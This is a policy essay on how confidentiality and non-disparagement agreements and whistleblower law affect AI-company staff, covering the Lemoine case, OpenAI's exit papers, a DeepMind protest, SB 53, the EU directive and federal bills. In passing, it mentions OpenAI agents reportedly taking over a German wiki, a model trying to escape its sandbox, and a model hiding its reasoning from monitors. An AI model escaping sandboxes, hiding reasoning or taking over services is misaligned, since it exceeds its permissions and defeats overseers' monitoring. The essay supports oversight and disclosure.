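The best-known case of an employee publishing a model's outputs is from 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for discriminatory language. He came to believe it was sentient and told his managers, who said the evidence did not support this. He also contacted people in Congress about what he considered unethical conduct by the company. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and in June he published a long conversation in which LaMDA described itself as a person and said it feared being turned off. Google dismissed him in July, citing violations of "clear employment and data security policies".

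Lemoine's view was that he had shared a conversation he had with a coworker, LaMDA. This would not have helped him much under a typical confidentiality agreement, because LaMDA was unreleased and he had access to it only through his job. Google's trade secret claim would have been weaker than its contract claim. It had demonstrated LaMDA in public in 2021 and described how it worked in a paper in January 2022, so it is not obvious what a rival could learn from one more conversation. Google did not need to prove either claim to fire him.

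The case also illustrates the difference between confidentiality and disparagement. The transcript was, if anything, flattering to Google, since it showed a chatbot that could discuss *Les Misérables* well enough to convince one of the company's engineers that it had feelings. A non-disparagement clause alone would probably not have covered publishing it.

Publishing the conversation let outsiders judge Lemoine's claim, and most experts who commented rejected it. They could see that he had asked leading questions. He disclosed that he had also combined several sessions into one and edited some of his own prompts. But readers could not ask LaMDA their own questions, which would have been a much better test. Google began letting some members of the public try a restricted version that August. The transcript did no obvious harm in the meantime, except to Google's ability to trust its staff with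 unreleased products.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its employees' equity to stop them from criticizing the company after they left. Much of an employee's pay came as units, which entitled the holder to part of OpenAI's future profits. Units vested once the employee had worked long enough to earn them, but departing staff found that they could still lose vested units.

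1. The equity documents required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days. This normally means a promise not to sue over past disputes, and an employee who read the documents on joining might have expected no more than that.
2. On leaving, the employee received the actual release, which also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The ban on criticism lasted for life.
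3. The agreement was itself secret. According to Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who exposed it and whom Willison quotes, even acknowledging that it existed would violate it.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units, which were often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could also shut people out of the company-run sales that were the only way to turn units into cash.

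Under the separation letter, departing employees with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to a passage reproduced by the blogger Hasnain. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy term made the ban on criticism more effective because it hid the reason for former employees' silence. Several senior people resigned from OpenAI that spring, including two leaders of its work on controlling very capable AI. Piper, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024), said people were guessing at the reasons "because no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". Outsiders could easily have taken the silence as a sign that former staff had no serious complaints.

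Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose his vested equity, which the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to say that the agreement existed, which helped make it public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Leaked documents made both accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Altman had signed papers, dated April 10, 2023, that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity very broad powers over former employees'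 units. Gizmodo took this to suggest that Altman did know. His signature does not prove that he read every page, but the practice had lasted about five years and affected everyone who left with equity.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company released most of them from the non-disparagement terms and promised to drop those terms from future exit papers. Kwon apologized for the distress.

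The release had one exception, for "mutual" clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. OpenAI could not fairly cancel its own promise, which the employee may have wanted, but it could have offered to release both sides. People who negotiate mutual terms also tend to be senior, so the exception may have kept the ban on criticism in place for some of those who knew the most. The release also left confidentiality obligations unchanged, so former employees who were now free to criticize OpenAI's safety culture still could not publish test results to support their criticism.

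Kokotajlo and others soon criticized the agreements publicly in the Right to Warn open letter, which Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discusses. In July, whistleblowers also told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any right to a whistleblower award. If so, the agreements would be hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures.

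### Anthropic's change

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, which came to light in a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote there in July 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that using them routinely conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

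Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's. McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, so departing employees who refused a severance agreement would lose the severance pay but keep their equity. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention the terms, which suggests that some former staff thought they had to keep the clause secret. Anthropic began its review only after the OpenAI scandal. For agreements already signed, its promise covered only safety concerns, and it is not always clear what counts as one. For instance, a complaint that the company exaggerates its models' abilities to investors might not qualify.

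### The protest at Google DeepMind

Google kept a lifetime ban in some British contracts for more than two years after OpenAI dropped its own. The ban became a public issue because of Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient. She resigned from Google DeepMind on October 20, 2026, over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

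Liguori told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). She spoke anyway, partly on the grounds that "talking about facts is not criticizing". That distinction is sensible in ordinary speech, but it would have been a risky defense in court, especially since she had also said she was ashamed to work at Google, which is clearly criticism. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she had been prepared for Google to fire her but was more worried about a lawsuit from a company worth about $3.5 trillion.

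Other employees then checked their own contracts and found similar terms. The Washington Post reported on the dispute on November 3, after reviewing one contract and interviewing two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) explains that the ban in that contract had no end date. Dozens of staff had joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal messaging platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that nobody outside Google knows how many people the ban covers.

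Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees, and an executive told British staff the same. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* also quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google has also changed its contracts for new employees. The A.V. Club reports that Google removed the agreement altogether, but Spider's Web and Radar Digital report that it cut only the part that extended the ban past the end of employment. If the latter two are right, new employees still may not publicly criticize the company until they leave.

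The protesters want Google to change existing contracts too. They are still uncertain what they can say despite an executive's assurance, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The assurance has some value, because an English court might well hold Google to it if the company sued someone who had relied on it to speak out. But most people would rather not argue this in court, and a later management could announce a different policy. Google could remove the doubt by sending everyone affected a short letter of release, much as OpenAI did in 2024, and would lose almost nothing by doing so if it never intends to use the clause.

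The A.V. Club's headline calls the clause an NDA, and its article describes staff as unable to share what they know about the dangers of AI. Removing the clause would only partly solve that problem. A DeepMind researcher who left under the new terms could call a model dangerous, but would normally still have to keep the test results confidential. Liguori was unusually free to make her case because she objected to contracts that newspapers had already covered. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she also talked about warnings to Google from its own staff and an outside consultancy over its deal with Israel, but The Intercept had reported on files about those warnings in 2025.

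### The employers' reasons

Employers have good reasons for confidentiality agreements. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and a departing employee could quickly pass the most valuable lessons to a rival. Some test records contain private data or hazardous details. Confidentiality also helps safety work, because testers who expect every draft to become public will write more cautiously, and managers may prefer not to have the worst findings in writing.

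None of these reasons applies to everything that a typical agreement covers. Employees reportedly knew for weeks that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, but they had no obvious right to tell anyone outside the company, even though this information would not have taught competitors anything valuable or helped anyone build a weapon. A narrower agreement could protect weights, training methods, personal data and dangerous details, while allowing staff to describe serious misbehavior by a model in general terms after a fixed period. Companies would object, sometimes rightly, that employees might misjudge which details are dangerous, but a developer could reduce that risk by offering to review drafts within a deadline.

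A non-disparagement clause is harder to defend. Employers mainly argue that a former employee's criticism can be unfair and difficult to answer. Spider's Web points out that staff who criticize their employer are not automatically impartial. They may misjudge a risk, lack the full context, or disagree with the company's strategy. The company may be unable to reply without revealing secrets or discussing the person's work record. In a settlement, the clause also gives both sides some peace, and an employee who receives severance pay in return may consider this a fair trade.

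Companies already have other protection against much of what they fear former employees might say. Confidentiality agreements cover secrets, and defamation law covers damaging false statements of fact. A non-disparagement clause mostly adds a ban on honest opinions and on true facts that are already public. These are the least dangerous things a former employee can say, since they cannot reveal a trade secret to a rival or teach anyone to build a weapon. They may also be useful, because an outsider who reads in a system card that a model tried to escape its sandbox often needs someone who worked on such tests to explain whether this is alarming.

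The argument that these clauses are a fair trade also depends on their terms. Someone who accepts extra money for silence has made a choice, but OpenAI offered people what they had already earned, and Google put its ban in the contract that people signed to get the job. A clause would be much easier to justify if the employee negotiated it with a lawyer's help and was paid for it, and if it had an end date and an exception for safety.

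Google also argues that employees have internal channels for their concerns. It told the BBC that these are safe to use and that it has strict policies against retaliation. Liguori tried to persuade the company internally. According to Breese, a senior manager turned down her request to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting, and when she posted news articles about it internally, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy on "aggressive language". She and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive against a deal with the Pentagon, which went ahead. Google did not have to agree with its staff, and it may have had reasonable grounds for its decisions. But the protesters wanted to inform the public, which internal channels cannot do.

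### Whether an unenforced clause still silences people

OpenAI and Google both defended themselves by pointing out that they had not enforced their terms. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who told the Post that if a clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The employee could be wrong about Google's motive, since companies often copy old contract language without thinking about it, but the clause can still intimidate people.

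OpenAI's case is good evidence that a non-disparagement clause can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced. By the company's own account, it never canceled anybody's vested equity. Former staff nevertheless said very little in public while the agreements were in force and secret, and several became outspoken within weeks of being released from them. A person deciding whether to speak had to weigh a small chance of losing perhaps a million dollars against a benefit that would mostly go to other people. Many would stay quiet even if they thought the company was bluffing, and their silence makes it harder to find out whether it is.

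The timing could have other explanations. Several prominent people had just resigned, so there was more to talk about, and press attention made it easier to find a reporter. A comparison of similar people with and without the clause would be better evidence. The closest research is on noncompetes, which bar employees from joining a rival. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. People with noncompetes were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts do not enforce such terms. Many of them named the noncompete as an important reason for turning down a rival's offer, and those who thought a lawsuit was likely were more likely to give this reason.

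The study compared workers without assigning contracts at random, so those who sign noncompetes may differ from those who don't in other ways. Noncompetes also restrict a person's next job, while non-disparagement clauses restrict criticism that most people would rarely voice anyway. Still, the threat of a lawsuit probably deters employees in both cases. It may even deter criticism more, because a new job comes with a salary and criticism usually doesn't.

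Some people speak out despite these clauses. Liguori spoke while she was still bound, before Google said it would not enforce the ban. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from DeepMind the same month, also criticized the company's oversight of military work to the BBC. Liguori told Ette Media that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", and Google's response suggests that she was right. But the people willing to take that risk are likely to have the strongest convictions or the most savings. Colleagues with milder doubts and less financial security might have given the public a more balanced account, but they have more reason to say nothing.

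Current employees would have reason to be careful even if Google deleted the clause. The two who spoke to the Post did so anonymously, though Google's stated policy forbids retaliation, and Liguori described colleagues as afraid of damaging their careers. A release from a contract protects former employees from a lawsuit, but current employees could still lose a promotion or their job.

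## Which disclosures whistleblower law protects

Whether whistleblower law protects a disclosure depends on who makes it, what it reports and who receives it. Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco has good evidence that the company published false statements about a catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower statutes forbid the company to retaliate if the engineer sends this evidence to the state's attorney general, but they do not apply if the engineer sends it to a newspaper. A contractor who knows the same facts may have no protection in either case.

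The table compares the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | People covered | Subjects covered | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of any law | Government and law enforcement, public bodies holding an inquiry, and superiors or colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53's employee provisions (Labor Code 1107.1) | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
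| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and their staff, job applicants, shareholders, volunteers | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public, under conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and superiors or colleagues who can act |
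| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal AI law | The employer and outside authorities |

Private-sector workers in the US have no general federal whistleblower protection. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that Congress has written separate statutes for particular industries, so a railroad worker who reports a safety violation has a federal remedy but an AI researcher usually doesn't. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a partial exception. It may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff probably now have this protection, but only for reports that concern investors.

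### California's two statutes

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of law, even if they are wrong. SB 53 gave developers new duties, so employees can now report more violations under this general statute, such as a company missing the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that staff can also report a company's misleading statements about its safety framework, but only to the authorities.

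SB 53 also added section 1107.1, which protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Who qualifies is unclear, and a court may have to decide. The theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property, so a broad reading might include everybody who works on information security. A narrow reading might include only the few people who study catastrophic risk.

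The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, so an employee who expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths does not meet it, nor does one who expects hundreds of deaths across separate incidents. The law also excludes human-directed cyberattacks of any scale, unless they fit one of its other categories. LawAI worries that these conditions will deter people from making disclosures, because the harm from a new kind of AI system is hard to estimate in advance.

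A developer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to get around section 1107.1, which, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, forbids any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains that they must give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. Employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore be unprotected by the statute if they lose their anonymity.

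The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of a company just over SB 53's $500 million threshold. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because a dismissed employee only has to show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

This rule helps, but motives are still hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company fired her within weeks, in January 2026. It said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

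### Europe's broader coverage

The AI Act extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, whether or not they were employees, and relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 doesn't protect a whistleblower's relatives and colleagues, as LawAI notes, although couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

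The Directive covers breaches of EU law rather than dangers in general. This limit matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking that rule. The Directive also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

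Each member state applies the EU Whistleblower Directive through its own law, so its effect on American companies is limited. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the European AI Office, which has a channel for AI whistleblowers, but doing so would probably not protect them from being fired in California. The Directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's London staff, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety. They don't need to identify a broken law, and in some circumstances they can go to the press.

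### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. It would also protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. Companies could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

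The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also offers reinstatement and double back pay. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection only for reports that a company violated federal AI law. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, but Section 1107.1 might not, because it applies only to AI developers. If it were overridden, employees in California would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers that break no law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law.

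Neither proposal appears to have become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that takes its provisions on audits and transparency reports from the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

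### Dangers that break no law

LawAI's guide gives the example of a model that can give extremely effective advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks if a user makes some effort to get around its safeguards. Suppose a developer finds this in testing and releases the model anyway. Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported it unless the release broke some law. SB 53 probably would not protect the employee either, because it lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not conventional explosives.

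Other statutes show that legislators can fill this gap. Illinois protects any employee who in good faith discloses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York has a similar rule. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same phrase in protecting government workers, so courts have interpreted it for decades. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required anyone to show that a catastrophe was likely.

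The Senate bill also requires the employee to believe that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting this condition. They argue that an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and that courts would need years to settle what "appropriately" means. The condition has some merit, since a company that promptly fixes a danger it finds has done what the public should want. But employees often can't see everything managers are doing about a problem, so the bill would work better if the company had to prove that its response was adequate.

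The bill may also leave some employees who disclose trade secrets unprotected. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the existing immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials covers suspected violations of law but not dangers that are legal. An employer might therefore argue that an employee who gave a regulator secret test data about a lawful but dangerous model acted unlawfully and has no protection. A judge might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could avoid the dispute by extending the immunity to disclosures about lawful dangers.

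### Contractors and outside evaluators

Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and look for weaknesses. An early version of SB 53 protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but later amendments removed contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Some people who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees. Others would have to rely on whatever their contracts allow.

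The Senate bill would cover individual contractors, but it would do little to protect the staff of an evaluation organization such as METR. If a METR employee found that a developer had misreported a dangerous result and told a member of Congress, the bill's wording would bar METR from firing that employee. But the developer is not the employer, and it could stop giving METR access. Gitau and colleagues point out that such evaluators often work under a partnership instead of a paid contract, which makes their position even weaker.

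One proposal would extend whistleblower protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court took a similar step in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), ruling that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The plaintiffs had worked for firms that ran mutual funds, and the funds had no employees of their own to report fraud.

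Whistleblower protection for outside evaluators could reduce testing. Most outside access is still voluntary, and developers might grant less of it if ending a partnership could lead to a lawsuit. That risk seems worth taking to protect confidential reports to a regulator, because an evaluator who cannot report a falsified result provides little oversight. The risk would be much smaller if the law also required developers to accept outside evaluation.

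### When the EU protects going public

Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive is the main existing rule on when someone may reveal a developer's wrongdoing to everyone. A person qualifies in any one of these situations:

1. They have already reported the breach to an outside authority, with or without first telling the employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
2. They reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
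3. They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably not solve the problem, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

An employer or authority usually has three months to respond, though an authority can take six in justified cases. Suppose an employee in Paris learns that a developer falsified a safety test, and tells the AI regulator. If the regulator does nothing for three months, the employee may go to a newspaper. If the developer plans to release the model in two weeks, an employee who wants to go public before then would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, which will be easier to invoke for a model that helps to make pathogens than for one that gives bad financial advice.

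Even when Article 15 allows a public disclosure, the Directive shields whistleblowers from liability for revealing secrets, including trade secrets, only if they reasonably believed that revealing them was necessary to expose the breach. The employee in Paris could probably publish the real score next to the false one. Publishing the test questions would be harder to defend, and publishing the model's weights would not be protected.

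American law gives private-sector employees no comparable right, and the Senate bill would not create one. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a version of Article 15 that excludes classified information. They suggest this would burden companies less than detailed safety rules, because developers could innovate freely as long as their staff could warn the public if something went wrong. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* makes the opposite point in its title. Gitau and colleagues are probably too optimistic, because a warning helps only if someone has the power to act on it.

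### The argument for a right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements had just become public, and the signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as Sayidali and colleagues quote. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

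1. People inside AI companies know things about the risks that nobody else knows, and the companies have little obligation to share them.
2. Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects reports of illegal activity, but many of these risks are not illegal.
3. A company may ignore warnings from its own staff, and governments do not yet oversee the industry effectively.
4. So when other channels have failed, companies should not punish employees who warn the public, even if the warning includes confidential information.

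The letter asked for promises from companies rather than a new statute. Its signers accepted that employees should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily. They also accepted that if a company has an anonymous process for reaching its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization, employees should use that process first.

Insiders have special knowledge. Outsiders exposed the German wiki episode without insiders' help, but only because OpenAI's agents had left thousands of posts on the open web. An unreleased model may leave no public evidence. Insiders can still be wrong, particularly if they see only part of a project, and they also know the secrets that would do the most damage if leaked. LawAI's guide warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain their rivals' methods by hiring away their staff. Such a law could also protect someone who published details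 that helped a foreign government or a criminal reproduce a dangerous capability. These objections are strong, but they don't apply to a general statement that reveals no methods, such as "The new model hid its reasoning from our monitors".

The claim that many risks are legal has weakened since 2024, because SB 53 and the AI Act have turned some bad safety practices into violations that an employee can report. But the conventional explosives example shows that gaps remain. Illinois and New York apply a "danger" standard to every industry, and companies there still keep secrets. A company may object that "danger" is vague, and that a disgruntled employee could use it to justify handing over almost any trade secret. If trade secrets are the main worry, LawAI suggests limiting protection to reports made to a secure government office. This would be a good way to handle risks that are legal,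 but only if the office acts on the reports.

That is not certain in California. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. Internal channels can fail too, as they apparently did in the wiki case. Critics of public disclosure can reply that governments should improve these channels before they let employees bypass them. Some officials are already seeking out insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful to control. He was due to testify before the New York City Council on October 5 at its speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But a hearing happens only if someone in government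 is interested, and a city council has limited power over a company in San Francisco.

Not every failed report justifies a public one, because the employee is the one who decides that the other channels have failed, and a secret can't be taken back once it is public. An aviation case shows both sides of this. In 2003 the US government warned its air marshals, the armed officers who guard passenger flights, of a possible hijacking plot, then canceled their overnight missions to save on hotels. A marshal, Robert MacLean, complained to a supervisor and to the department's inspector general, who did not stop the plan. He then told a reporter, and after an outcry in Congress the government reversed its decision within a day. It later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal whistleblower law did not exclude his disclosure from protection, even though regulations had forbidden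 it.

Hijackers could have learned from the leak which flights had no guards, so the government's security concern was real. But MacLean had tried other channels first, the danger was urgent, and the public could do something about it. An employee of an AI company could be in much the same position if the company were about to release a dangerous model. The case for protection is weaker if the danger is years away or if the warning has to include the dangerous method itself. These points support a rule like Article 15, with its limit on unnecessary detail, extended to cover serious dangers that break no law. They do not support a general right to publish internal documents.

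### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In response, Representative Greg Casar said this looked like "firing whistleblowers". On the facts known so far, whistleblower law probably does not protect what they allegedly did, but this does not settle whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

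OpenAI said the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on October 9 the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but didn't specify them.

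The researchers had given their own account the day before in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says the company was making up its policies as it went along.
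- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. He says he did so in discussion with executives and board members, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
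- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

All three deny giving The Information the material for a September article about OpenAI models whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. The letter also mentions a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

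The public still does not know what the three allegedly shared, which organization received it or what the company's rules said at the time. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, which conflicts with Korbak's account. The accounts could be compatible if OpenAI approved of the work with outsiders but objected to particular documents. OpenAI could clear up some of this by publishing the relevant policy and saying in general terms how each person broke it. It may have good reasons to say little about personnel matters, but the researchers have already discussed their cases in public.

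California protects whistleblowers who tell the government, law enforcement or people inside the company, but not those who tell private groups or the press, according to Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI whom Nolan quotes. Bullock knew of no law that protects sharing information with an outside safety organization, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. But he added that this didn't make the firings right, and he declined to judge them without knowing what the researchers had shared and with whom.

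The researchers might still have a claim if they had also reported a suspected violation or a catastrophic danger internally and that report contributed to their dismissal. They write in their letter that OpenAI employees could raise safety concerns openly, but they don't describe a specific report of this kind. Their main defense is that they were doing authorized work, which is different from whistleblowing. If they are right, OpenAI punished them for something it had permitted. That would be unfair, but it might not be illegal, because California employers can generally fire people without a good reason.

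Good arguments support Bullock's view that the law should not protect this kind of sharing. A private group cannot order a company to fix anything and may have no legal duty to keep a secret. An employee could also choose a sympathetic group with poor security. But METR's staff may understand a worrying transcript much better than a state official would, and telling one careful organization is less risky than telling the public. The signers of the 2024 letter wanted employees to be able to reach an independent organization for similar reasons. Even the EU Directive handles this badly, since it can protect someone who tells a newspaper but has no category for a confidential report to a nonprofit.

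A government could solve much of this problem by approving a few outside organizations to receive reports and requiring them to protect secrets. Britain already does something similar for child welfare by including the NSPCC, a children's charity, on its official list of bodies to which workers can report concerns.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the firings may discourage staff from working with outside evaluators. Koch, whose organization supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the firings came about two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The researchers asked the company to keep its promise of employee-like access for evaluators and to explain clearly how employees may work with them. Such an explanation would be useful even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three, because a company can enforce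 clear rules without frightening people who follow them.

### Anonymous sources in the press

Some insiders who spoke to Mills for the November 24, 2026, Axios report thought companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Mills named none of them, and some of her sources worked outside the two companies.

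California's whistleblower statutes do not protect an employee who gives this kind of interview, and neither federal proposal would. Federal labor law protects many workers who talk to reporters about their own pay and conditions, but it often would not cover a warning about danger to the public. The sources therefore depended on anonymity. California law makes it hard to force a journalist to name a source, but an employer can search its own message and access logs to look for one.

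The published claims were general and did not include instructions for reproducing the behavior they described. Both companies also got a chance to respond. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

Readers cannot check such a report. They do not know how many of the sources work at each company, how many saw the test results themselves, or whether colleagues who disagreed chose not to talk. A named employee with a transcript would be more convincing but would probably lose their job. An employee who took the same evidence to California's attorney general might have legal protection, but the public might never hear about it.

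## What contracted and invited evaluators may publish

A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests the developer's models or practices under an agreement with it. The evaluator can sign its findings and explain how it reached them, whereas readers of an anonymous interview have to trust people they can't identify. What the evaluator may publish depends mostly on the agreement.

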